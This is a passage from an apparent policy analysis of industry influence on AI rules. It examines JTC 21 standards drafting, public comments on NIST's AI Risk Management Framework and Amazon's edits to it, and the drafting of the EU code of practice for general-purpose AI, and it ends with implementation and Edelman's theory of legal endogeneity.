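These complaints deserve some caution because people who rarely attend meetings are not the best witnesses to what happens there, and a start-up that complains may simply dislike regulation. The three researchers also have their own interests. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems, Ebel works for the same company, and Jäck works for the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst. Still, the interviews are useful because they come from industry. "Industry input" to JTC 21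 mostly means input from companies that can spare the staff, and the standard those companies would choose could hurt a smaller competitor as well as the public.

### Six drafts for a small group

By autumn 2025 most of the standards were badly late. Work on datasets and on bias, for example, had not produced a working draft. In October, the boards above JTC 21 asked it to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC said "already-active experts" would make up the group. The working groups would then receive each text "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.

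The decision made drafting more important because it gave the writing to fewer people and came with the exception that lets the late standards skip the formal vote and defer enquiry comments. Suppose the drafting group wrote "should" where a consumer organisation wanted "shall". If the working group did not change the word in its final comments and the national bodies approved the draft, companies could use the weaker clause for years before a revision.

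Choosing experts who were already active was sensible, since a newcomer would have needed months to catch up. It also favoured people whose employers could pay for their time. But several of the most active experts in JTC 21 come from civil society, so a small group could have given civil society a larger share of the seats than before. CEN-CENELEC's announcement did not name the members, but it said the Annex III organisations had been consulted about the decision.

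Some working-group experts objected, and the chair of JTC 21 drew up a plan with the convenors and project leaders to take their concerns into account. ETUC refers to several small groups rather than one.

The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. By October 2026 only EN 18286 was finished, and the ordinary working group had reached agreement on it the day the boards began the meeting that produced the shortcut.

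## What public comments change

JTC 21's drafts are closed to the public, but American agencies usually publish both their drafts and the comments they receive. A consultation record consists of the agency's notice, the comments, the successive drafts and any reasons the agency gives for its decisions. Anyone can use it to compare what each commenter publicly requested, and the evidence they offered, with how the wording changed afterwards.

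The record leaves out private contacts, such as the lobbying before a proposal that Yackee studied. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) studied 125 American rules and found that agencies' dealings with attentive groups went well beyond formal comments. Lobbying also continues after the comment period, during White House review. Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare rules before and after that review, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*.

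A missing comment is also hard to interpret. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists 76 submissions from 2022, including ones from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two companies may have liked the draft, had no time to read it, or talked to officials at one of NIST's workshops.

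### Comments before and after there is a draft

An agency usually issues a request for information before it has drafted any text. It asks open questions, such as which risks a framework should cover, so a company can propose a whole approach. But researchers who want to trace the effect of these responses have no earlier draft to compare with the result. Once the agency publishes a draft, commenters mostly argue about wording, and researchers can see every change. Consultation records therefore give better evidence about comments on drafts than about earlier responses, although the later comments probably have less room to change the outcome.

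After its request for information on the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST took comments on a concept paper from December 2021, a first draft from March 2022 and a second draft from August 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on second draft AI Risk Management Framework*. Congress had ordered the framework in 2020, so even the first of these rounds came after the decision to create it.

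Some commenters took part in several rounds. *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) came from Berkeley researchers who had already answered the request for information and commented on the concept paper. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, did the same. Commenting in every round takes far less time than attending a standards committee for years, and commenters don't have to join a national body first.

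### Who supplies the evidence

Tran and colleagues examined what evidence commenters give American officials who are considering AI policy. Their November 2026 paper covers 40 dockets (public files for proposed rules or requests for information) from 10 federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and discarded 10,452 for being under two pages long. About four-fifths of the discarded comments came from individuals. Removing duplicates and unreadable files left 2,664 comments.

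Removing duplicate comments makes sense in a study of evidence, but it also removes much of what ordinary people said. For example, an animator and a small-business owner sent nearly identical letters objecting to AI companies' demands for exceptions to copyright law.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the citations, using separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. The researchers checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. Depending on the kind of citation, the model found 81 to 90% of the citations they had marked, and 80 to 82% of those it extracted were correct.

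The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government resources and other websites. They used simple rules where they could, such as looking for web addresses ending in .gov, and had Claude Opus 5 search the web for many of the rest. They kept only Claude's high-confidence answers, and 620 of the 623 they checked were correct. Sorting the commenters was harder, and an automated tool gave the right industry code to 84 of 100 test organisations, although the researchers again dropped its less confident answers.

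The comparison below holds the length of the comment constant and sets the figure for business at 1.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 |
| Government | 2.15 | 5.57 |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 1.13 (no clear difference) |
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the model, a business comment of typical length has about four citations, while a university comment of the same length has nearly ten.

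These results bear on information capture, a term used by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who led the study of air-pollution rules. It means companies gaining control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. For example, an agency with three people on a subject might receive 5,000 pages of test results and end up relying on the company that sent them to explain them. If AI companies were doing this through public comments, their comments should cite many technical sources. Instead, they cite fewer sources than almost everyone else's, and Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies achieve information capture through comments alone.

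That conclusion is reasonable, but comparing comments of equal length leaves out part of what the comparison is meant to test. In the same model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would be expected to have about as many citations. Businesses also sent more comments than any other group, 709 of the 2,664. A regulator could receive a lot of material from companies even if each page had few citations.

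Many trade associations speak for the same companies, and the associations cited legal sources at 3.33 times the rate of businesses. A company can send a short letter about its own products and leave the legal argument to its association, so business comments alone understate what industry supplies. A company's most valuable contribution may also have no citation. If a developer writes that its safety filter blocks 2% of harmless medical questions, nobody outside the company can easily check the figure, but officials may still rely on it.

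Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this analysis did so at least once, and businesses did not differ reliably from other groups. Thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, 38 commenters in all, accounted for 54.8% of self-citations. A regulator worried about hearing the same few voices should therefore look at particular organisations as well as at industry. Self-citation can also be sensible, since a developer may be the only one to have tested its model.

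These findings do not measure influence. Tran and colleagues did not examine what officials did with the evidence, partly because many of the dockets had not yet led to any regulation. They also kept only dockets that had produced some government response, such as guidance or a report. The study would therefore exclude any case in which companies persuaded an agency to drop a subject and publish nothing.

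### Whether agencies change the rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters, but not other commenters, influenced the content of final rules. Business had more influence when it made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of business bias.

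The Center for Progressive Reform cites what appears to be the same research, describing it as a study of 40 rules from four agencies that regulate transport and workplaces. Businesses sent 57% of the comments, government bodies 19%, and everyone else 22%. Businesses influenced these rules by commenting on published proposals, so the agencies had not settled everything before publishing them. But the finding is based on a match between what commenters wanted and how the rules changed, and the agencies may have had their own reasons for making those changes.

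Alexander Love's more recent study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 suggests that comments have less influence. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will survive in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

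Agencies have an obligation to respond to comments (Levin, 2025), and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important one. When an agency discusses a large company's comment at length, it may simply be preparing for a lawsuit from that company.

Love's result is compatible with a bias towards business. Agencies could reject most comments and still make most of their changes for companies. Some of the two-thirds could be successes for business, since a company that asks an agency to keep a clause gets what it wants when nothing changes. In the other third, the comments may not have caused the changes, because an agency may cite a comment in support of a change it had already planned.

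The effect of comments should be judged against how often agencies revise their proposals anyway. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke proposed EPA rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor emissions. They used a language model to match these with public comments, and compared 12,243 obligations with the final rules. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. Most of the revised obligations had attracted no comments.

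Suppose a company asks the EPA to change ten obligations that few others mention. If these obligations are typical, the EPA will revise about five of them whether or not the company writes, though not necessarily in the way the company wanted. The company could truthfully report that the EPA had changed half the obligations it complained about.

The comments may not explain the gap between 69.0% and 51.5% either. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Controversial rules may attract both more comments and more revisions. Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter. If the agency were just counting supporters and opponents, the pattern would probably be different.

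Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when the request was substantive. A count of accepted edits will therefore overstate the influence of a company that asks for many small ones.

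### Amazon's edits to the NIST framework

Two NIST documents on AI have been through several rounds of comments. NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on preventing misuse of powerful AI models, in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. It was still a draft in August 2025, according to an update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024). The Risk Management Framework has a final text, so it is the better test of what comments change.

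Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, proposed 11 changes to the August 2022 draft, most of them as replacement text. The table compares six of them with the framework NIST published.

| Subject | August 2022 draft | Amazon's request | Final framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | AI systems can make them worse | Say this happens "without proper controls", and that AI with controls can fix them | Both points added, but AI can "mitigate and manage" rather than fix them |
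| Trustworthiness | Seven characteristics | Make the list open-ended and say that developers must balance its items | Both changes made |
| Safety | No physical or psychological harm, and no danger to life, health, property or the environment | Delete "physical or psychological harm" | Deleted |
| Bias | AI can spread it far beyond traditional discrimination | Delete the comparison | Replaced with a milder warning about speed and scale |
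| Developers and deployers | No such passage | Say that they see risk differently, and that deployers are responsible for a trustworthy system | First point added; responsibility shared |
| ISO standards | No separate section | Add a section comparing them with the framework | Not added |

The passage on developers and deployers shows most clearly what a comment can do. A developer might train a general-purpose model that a deployer then uses to screen job applicants. Amazon proposed a sentence saying that a developer who makes software available, "such as pre-trained models", can see risk differently from whoever deploys the model. The final framework contains nearly the same sentence, including the example of pre-trained models. NIST is very unlikely to have arrived at this wording by itself, although another commenter could have submitted the same text.

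But Amazon's next sentence, "The AI deployer has the responsibility to create a trustworthy AI system", mattered more to a company that sells AI models to other businesses. NIST instead wrote that everyone involved shares responsibility for designing, developing and deploying a trustworthy system. If the hiring tool rejected too many disabled applicants, Amazon's version would have assigned responsibility to the employer, while NIST's assigns it to both the employer and the developer. Software that compared Amazon's comment with the final text would find a close match and overstate Amazon's success. When Fan and Yao checked their own method by hand, they also found that similarity between texts was a poor guide to whether a legal duty had changed.

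According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the draft's definition of safety included "physical or psychological harm". NIST had presented the definition as a quotation from an ISO document, and it removed those words after Amazon pointed out that the ISO document did not contain them. Amazon was right, and an editor at NIST might have caught the mistake without help, but NIST could also have kept the words outside the quotation. Without them, a company whose chatbot makes distressed users feel worse can more easily argue that the definition doesn't apply, depending on how broadly one reads "health" in the definition.

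Both changes can be defended, since developers and deployers do see different risks and a framework should quote its sources correctly. They fall far short of the standard of proof for capture that Carpenter and Moss set out, but they are good evidence that a company can change the wording of an important government document late in the process, with a few pages of edits and no vote.

Other commenters got less of what they asked for. Avanade (2022), a technology consultancy, wrote that "privacy-enhanced" sounded "like a marketing slogan", but NIST kept the phrase. The ACLU wanted communities affected by AI to have more than a "consultative" role and to become key decision-makers in how organisations develop it. The final framework still leaves outsiders in a consultative role, telling organisations to collect and consider their feedback. The size of the requests may explain why Amazon got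 more of what it wanted than the ACLU did. Amazon mostly asked for new sentences, while the ACLU asked for companies to give up some of their power, and Shapiro's results suggest that agencies grant smaller requests more often, whoever makes them.

The framework's most convenient features for companies were also in the draft before Amazon edited it. The August 2022 text already described the framework as voluntary, "pro-innovation" and "non-prescriptive", and said it was not a compliance mechanism. Any company influence on these features must have come earlier, where it is harder to trace. *NIST Will Cultivate Trust in AI by Developing a Framework for AI Risk Management* (2022) describes how the first draft sorted the characteristics of trustworthy AI into three classes (technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles). In the second draft, NIST replaced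 these classes with a single list of seven characteristics, a bigger change than any of Amazon's edits.

The Information Technology Industry Council was happy that NIST had included some of its earlier feedback in the second draft, and the ACLU also found changes of the kind it wanted. In its comments on the first draft, the council had asked NIST to align the framework with ISO and IEC standards. Amazon gave the same reason for its edit to the definition of safety. When companies have helped write the international standards, as they did in SC 42, a request for alignment can bring that work into an American document without anyone having to defend it again.

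The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations for the guidance on misuse. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which wanted stricter regulation, welcomed several changes that matched its own feedback. Both may be right, because NIST could have taken different points from each, but groups also have reason to tell their members and donors that their comments worked. The software trade association SIIA had asked NIST to label some practices "aspirational" where it could not yet give technical guidance on how to carry them out. This label would let a company say it followed the guidance without adopting those practices, though it would also make clear that nobody yet knew how to carry them out.

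### The AI Action Plan

The consultation on the US AI Action Plan was much larger but is less useful as evidence. When President Trump ordered officials to write the plan in January 2025, the order already stated the plan's aim as American dominance in AI. The White House then asked for ideas, received more than 10,000 comments, and published the plan in July. It released no draft in between, so the comments can be compared only with the final plan.

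OpenAI, for example, asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. The plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds, which partly met the first request, but it left out copyright. An administration that had promised to remove barriers to AI might well have written the passage on state laws without hearing from OpenAI. The omission of copyright is just as hard to interpret, because officials may have rejected the request, left the question to the courts, or wanted to avoid a fight with artists and publishers.

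## The drafting of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much easier to study than JTC 21's standards or the AI Action Plan because its drafts were published, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July 2025. The December draft also explains why many of the clauses were changed. These explanations are valuable because, without them, a match between a company's request and new wording is weak evidence of influence.

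The code spells out what the AI Act requires from companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. All of these companies need a copyright policy, and they must document their models unless the models are open-source and pose no systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties, according to their statement reproduced with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

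### Why the EU used a code

The AI Act relies heavily on harmonised standards (CSIS, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*), but its Article 56 provides for a code of practice for general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that legislators added the rules for these models late in the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the code was due by 2 May 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The first AI Act standard took more than three years, so a standard for these models would almost certainly have been late. The drafters described the code as a possible "bridge" until standards exist. It has less legal force than a harmonised standard because following it brings no presumption of conformity, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence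 Code of Practice* (2025).

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report written with the German group LobbyControl, argues that after heavy lobbying, negotiators severely weakened the binding duties in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. If so, companies may have gained more from the choice of a code than from anything they did during the drafting. But someone would also have had to write the technical detail for stricter duties.

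### Who wrote it, and who could talk to the writers

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code in four working groups. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests in the outcome. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald led risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led technical safeguards, and the former MEP Marietje Schaake led governance. No company employee wrote the text, and participants did not vote on it.

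Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They could comment in writing on every draft, and 354 responded to the first and 336 to the second. Model providers could also attend workshops with the chairs in each round. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees.

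Everyone else met the chairs in large online meetings. Participants submitted questions beforehand and voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said that participants without a speaking slot could respond only with emojis. The deadline to apply for a slot sometimes passed before participants had seen the draft.

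| Date | Step | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Written consultation closes, with 427 submissions | All interested groups |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop with the chairs | Model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, with two weeks for comments | All participants |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with comments until 15 January | All participants |
| Week of 13 January 2025 | Working-group meetings | All participants |
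| Week of 20 January 2025 | Workshops with the chairs | Model providers |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments until 30 March | All participants |
| Week of 24 March 2025 | Fourth round of workshops | Model providers |
| After the third draft | First dedicated workshop | Civil society |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | |

The first provider workshop took place three weeks before the first draft. Other groups could send written views at that point but had no workshop in which to discuss them with the chairs. Civil society got its workshop only in the last round, when, according to van der Geest, the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

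Companies also lobbied national governments, whose representatives on the EU's AI Board would help assess the finished code. On 10 February 2025, nearly four weeks after the comment period on the second draft had closed, Microsoft sent a paper on that draft to the German economy ministry, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025). Campaign groups could also write to ministries, but few have staff in several capitals.

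The public record stops with the comments on the third draft, more than three months before the final text. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, alleged that a few leading US companies got private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version during this period. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati worked on the AI Act at a think tank. If they were right, these companies had their best access when nobody else could see how the draft was changing.

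### Four disputed provisions

| Provision | Main change | Matches a company request? | Evidence of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Narrowed in December 2024 | Yes | The chairs cite providers' concerns |
| Publication of risk reports | Eased in December 2024, then reduced to summaries in July 2025 | Yes | The chairs cite providers' feedback for the December change |
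| Discrimination as a systemic risk | Made optional in March 2025 | Yes | Only the match |
| Copyright checks on other firms' datasets | Weakened in March 2025, removed in July | Yes | Only the match |

The first draft called for independent experts to test models with systemic risk before deployment. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the AI Act did not yet provide for such audits. Providers objected that there were too few established evaluators, that the testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could become a system of official approval. Other groups wanted mandatory testing.

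Five weeks later, Oliver, Peukert and the other chairs narrowed the duty to use outside assessors in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company now needed them only if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself, or could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own staff. For example, a model that was much better at hacking than its rivals would need outside testing, while a cheaper version of an existing model probably would not. The chairs said they were responding to both sides, and listed the providers' concerns one by one.

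Companies wanted further changes to the provisions on outside assessment. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) objected that mandatory outside assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) opposed giving evaluators computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access to models. The think tank interface (2025) argued that strict outside assessment was vital, and said the question was still "fiercely contested" in March.

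The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable existing one or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. This is close to the December rule. Providers won a large concession early on, but further lobbying did not remove the requirement.

A Model Report records a model's risks and what the company has done about them. Providers complained that publishing these reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. In response, the chairs used the second draft to let companies redact commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do little for society. They clarified that a company could publish a model card or system card, which developers usually release anyway, instead of a summarised or redacted report. The chairs also made the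 report due to the AI Office at release, because providers feared that sending it earlier would look like asking for permission.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, wanted the risk assessments to be public and complained that the phrase "are encouraged" appeared 30 times in the second draft. Google called the public transparency duties excessive. Under the final code, companies publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Google got much of what it wanted, but the chairs' December explanations came before this change, so they are not evidence of why it happened.

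The first draft's systemic risks included large-scale discrimination, alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. The second draft divided the risks into those every provider had to examine, which still included "large-scale, illegal discrimination", and additional ones to consider. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for the discrimination risk to become optional. CAIDP, by contrast, asked for "violations of fundamental rights at scale" to be named as a systemic risk.

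The third draft moved discrimination to the list of risks that are optional to examine. The final text requires every provider of these models to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but it doesn't show that they caused the change. The chairs also had a legal reason for the change. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, and a crude hiring tool can discriminate as badly as an advanced one. However, the Act's definition also mentions fundamental rights, and a bias in one popular model could spread to the thousands of hiring tools built on it. The drafters had made much the same point in December. The opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)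 attributes the revisions only to stakeholder feedback in general.

An insider told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside testing was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In its paper to the German economy ministry, Microsoft called for removing two measures, one on checking datasets obtained from other firms and one on ensuring lawful access to protected works. Google wanted companies to be required to make only "reasonable efforts". Authors wanted a list of every title used in training, because without it they could not know whether to complain.

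In the third draft, published in March, companies had to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets. The December draft had already required only "reasonable and proportionate efforts", although Corporate Europe Observatory presents the March wording as a concession. The bigger change was in what those efforts had to achieve. In December, a company buying a dataset had to seek assurances from the seller, examine whether they were plausible, and check random samples if the assurances were not good enough, whereas in March it only had to seek information. The final copyright chapter has no measure on datasets from other firms, though it still covers lawful access when a company collects material from the web. Microsoft therefore got one of its two requested deletions in full. The authors did not get the list they requested, but the AI Office was handling the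 public summary of training data in a separate template, so the chairs may not have been free to grant it.

### What companies failed to remove

Companies also won on how to measure compliance. The second draft included key performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. Google argued that these indicators created perverse incentives. The third draft dropped all of them but tightened some reporting duties.

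Other provisions survived. Microsoft wanted providers to assess only the model, not the products built with it. Under the final safety chapter, providers are still expected to consider the surrounding software where they can reasonably foresee it, and to keep monitoring a model after release. The first draft's commitments to obey websites' instructions to crawlers and to avoid piracy sites also remained in some form. Google, when it announced that it would sign, still complained of departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

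The code required companies to estimate, before training a model, how much computing power they would use. Some objected that this created an extra burden. The chairs replied that training runs are so expensive that no company is likely to start one without such an estimate. They kept the requirement but let companies skip the notification for models they had strong reason to believe they would not sell in the EU.

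At least one provision was a rough compromise. Google and Microsoft objected to reporting every six months, and Microsoft wanted reviews only when a model's risks changed substantially. The final text requires a company to review its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing.

Industry groups were still unhappy. The German association Bitkom (2025) found the final code simpler than the early drafts but considered its testing duties too broad and vague, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the burden disproportionate. Trade associations complain about most regulation, so the clauses that survived are better evidence of industry's influence than the complaints. Companies also disagreed among themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, had objected to the choice of systemic risks since the first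 draft. It repeated the objection in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the third draft, and wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate dangers.

### Privileged access or necessary consultation

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that large technology companies used "structural advantages" to weaken the code. The Commission defends the workshops by saying that providers are the code's "main addressees", and the chairs stress that they were independent and consulted widely. Both accounts have some merit, since somebody has to find out whether a rule is workable and providers know most about their own models. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the process a possible compromise, because it gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require. Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model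 developers. They did in number, but not in time spent with the chairs.

The chairs' explanations show that providers' concerns changed the December text, but not that the workshops were decisive, because providers also submitted written comments and the same arguments might have succeeded in writing alone. Minutes of the workshops would help to settle this, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received them, despite a commitment to share them.

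The chairs also had help handling the comments. The Commission had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the process, and sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that these contractors reviewed or summarised written input. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. Nobody has shown that the contractors altered or left out any comment.

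The companies' strongest advantage may have been that they could refuse to sign. A voluntary code that no major developer adopted would have embarrassed the Commission, and Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. One civil society participant thought the Commission wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati replied that the Commission could give the code general validity without the companies' signatures, and that any company staying out would have to spend more to prove compliance. The threat was therefore weaker than it looked, but it could still work if officials measured success by signatures.

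### Independent chairs compared with a committee

In JTC 21, an expert whose employer sells AI can propose a clause, edit the draft or delay consensus. A company that wanted to change the code had to persuade independent drafters, and could not block a draft by continuing to object. This probably helped the chairs finish in under ten months and keep outside testing in the text. The code's drafting is also better documented, because the chairs published their drafts and gave reasons for many of their changes.

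But the process that kept companies from drafting the code also kept every other participant from drafting it. ETUC and ANEC can argue over wording inside JTC 21's working groups, whereas Article 19 could only send comments on the code and hope that other participants voted for its questions. A campaign group with one persistent expert may well have more influence in a committee than as one of nearly 1,000 participants sending comments to a few chairs.

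The Commission's bargaining position also differed from the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, in which companies needed something from it. The code was voluntary, and the Commission wanted companies to sign it. Independent drafting could not remove the resulting pressure to accommodate them, which would probably have been weaker if the chairs had been writing a binding rule.

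## Putting a standard into use

After the chairs published the final code of practice in July 2025, each provider of general-purpose models had to decide whether to sign it. Those that signed had to work out what the code required of their own models, and the AI Office had to decide how closely to check. These are all implementation decisions. For a standard on hiring software, implementation has five parts.

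| Part | Question about the hiring software | Who mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Official recognition | Does following the standard count as complying with the law? | The European Commission |
| Timing | When does the provider have to comply? | Legislators |
| Interpretation | How much testing for bias is "appropriate"? | The provider at first, later regulators and courts |
| Checking | Does anybody outside the company look at the test results? | National authorities, sometimes outside assessors |
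| Everyday practice | Does a recruiter ever overrule the software? | The provider and the employer |

Companies make some of these decisions themselves, whereas in drafting they usually have to persuade somebody else.

### Why this stage might be decisive

A vague text leaves important choices to whoever applies it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the planned standard on accuracy includes general metrics but no threshold that a system must meet before sale. A hiring tool that misjudges 2% of applicants and one that misjudges 20% could in principle both comply. Under the code of practice, providers similarly choose measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and justify their choice.

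But this wording was chosen during drafting. If a company argued for "appropriate" at that stage, it gained the freedom to interpret the word then and only used it later. That freedom also carries a risk for the company, because a regulator may decide that its testing was not appropriate.

Providers of high-risk systems also mostly assess themselves. They do not need a regulator's approval before selling a system, and only a few kinds of system need an outside assessment. Providers themselves decide whether their system is high-risk, which can be difficult. For example, an AI agent that trains employees at work might or might not count as vocational training. In 2023 the German AppliedAI Initiative examined 106 uses of AI and could not clearly classify nearly 40% of them. Legislators had not finished the Act then, so the share may be lower now.

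National authorities can still check a company's self-assessment. They can demand the company's documents and datasets, inspect its premises without warning and, under certain conditions, see its source code. They can also make the company withdraw the product, and a careless self-assessment would then be evidence against the company.

These powers matter only if somebody uses them. Take the earlier hiring tool, whose provider would have to spend €600,000 a year to stop it from wrongly rejecting disabled applicants. Suppose the provider expects a fine of €3 million if an authority finds the fault. Fixing the tool is then cheaper only if the chance of a fine is above 20% a year (600,000 ÷ 3,000,000). An authority that examines one tool in fifty each year gives the provider little financial reason to comply. The provider may still comply for other reasons. Employers who fear a lawsuit may refuse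 to buy software without seeing test results, and some companies comply simply because the law requires it.

Governments find it hard to hire the specialists needed to check AI. The AI Office had 125 staff across six units in late 2025, while the chairs of the code of practice thought it needed 200 for the AI Act alone. Gardhouse and colleagues put the Office's pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 a year. Britain's AI Security Institute offers $126,000 to $175,000, and senior experts in the European offices of leading AI companies can earn $241,000 to $422,000.

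Weak checking makes companies' own choices more important, but it isn't itself company influence, and it doesn't show that their input caused the weakness. A regulator can be understaffed even if no company lobbied against its budget.

Even a careful provider cannot control how customers use its product. The AI Act requires providers to build in human oversight or tell the customer how to arrange it. The customer must assign competent people to the task, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty for the customer to implement the provider's more complex measures. Recruiters with hundreds of applications to review, for example, might never use a hiring tool's override button, even if it is well designed.

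### How company practice becomes the legal test

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described how companies can shape the law without lobbying. Her theory of legal endogeneity holds that courts and regulators gradually come to accept whatever companies already do as compliance. "Endogenous" means coming from within, and here a law's meaning comes from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

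Edelman developed the theory from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do to avoid it. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to other employers, until every responsible employer seemed to have them. Judges then began to treat a complaint procedure as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether the procedure worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use their procedures.

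*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time. The trend fits the theory, but judges may also have deferred more because the procedures had improved.

Legal endogeneity, unlike capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, does not require intent. An employer may adopt a complaint procedure in good faith, and the judge may never meet a lobbyist. Comparing drafts of the law would not reveal it, since the wording can stay the same while its meaning changes.

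This process could occur under AI rules in several ways. The "state of the art" in the code of practice depends heavily on what leading developers do, so if most of them dropped a costly kind of test, the AI Office might find it harder to require it. EN 18286, the quality management standard, covers written procedures and responsibilities, which are the kind of structure Edelman studied. An inspector with little time could easily take a complete set of procedures as a sign that a hiring tool itself is fair.

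However, the Commission has to assess a harmonised standard before it brings any legal benefit, whereas nobody assessed American complaint procedures before judges started to rely on them. Officials who borrow from company practice might also borrow from the most careful company, and the others would then have to catch up.

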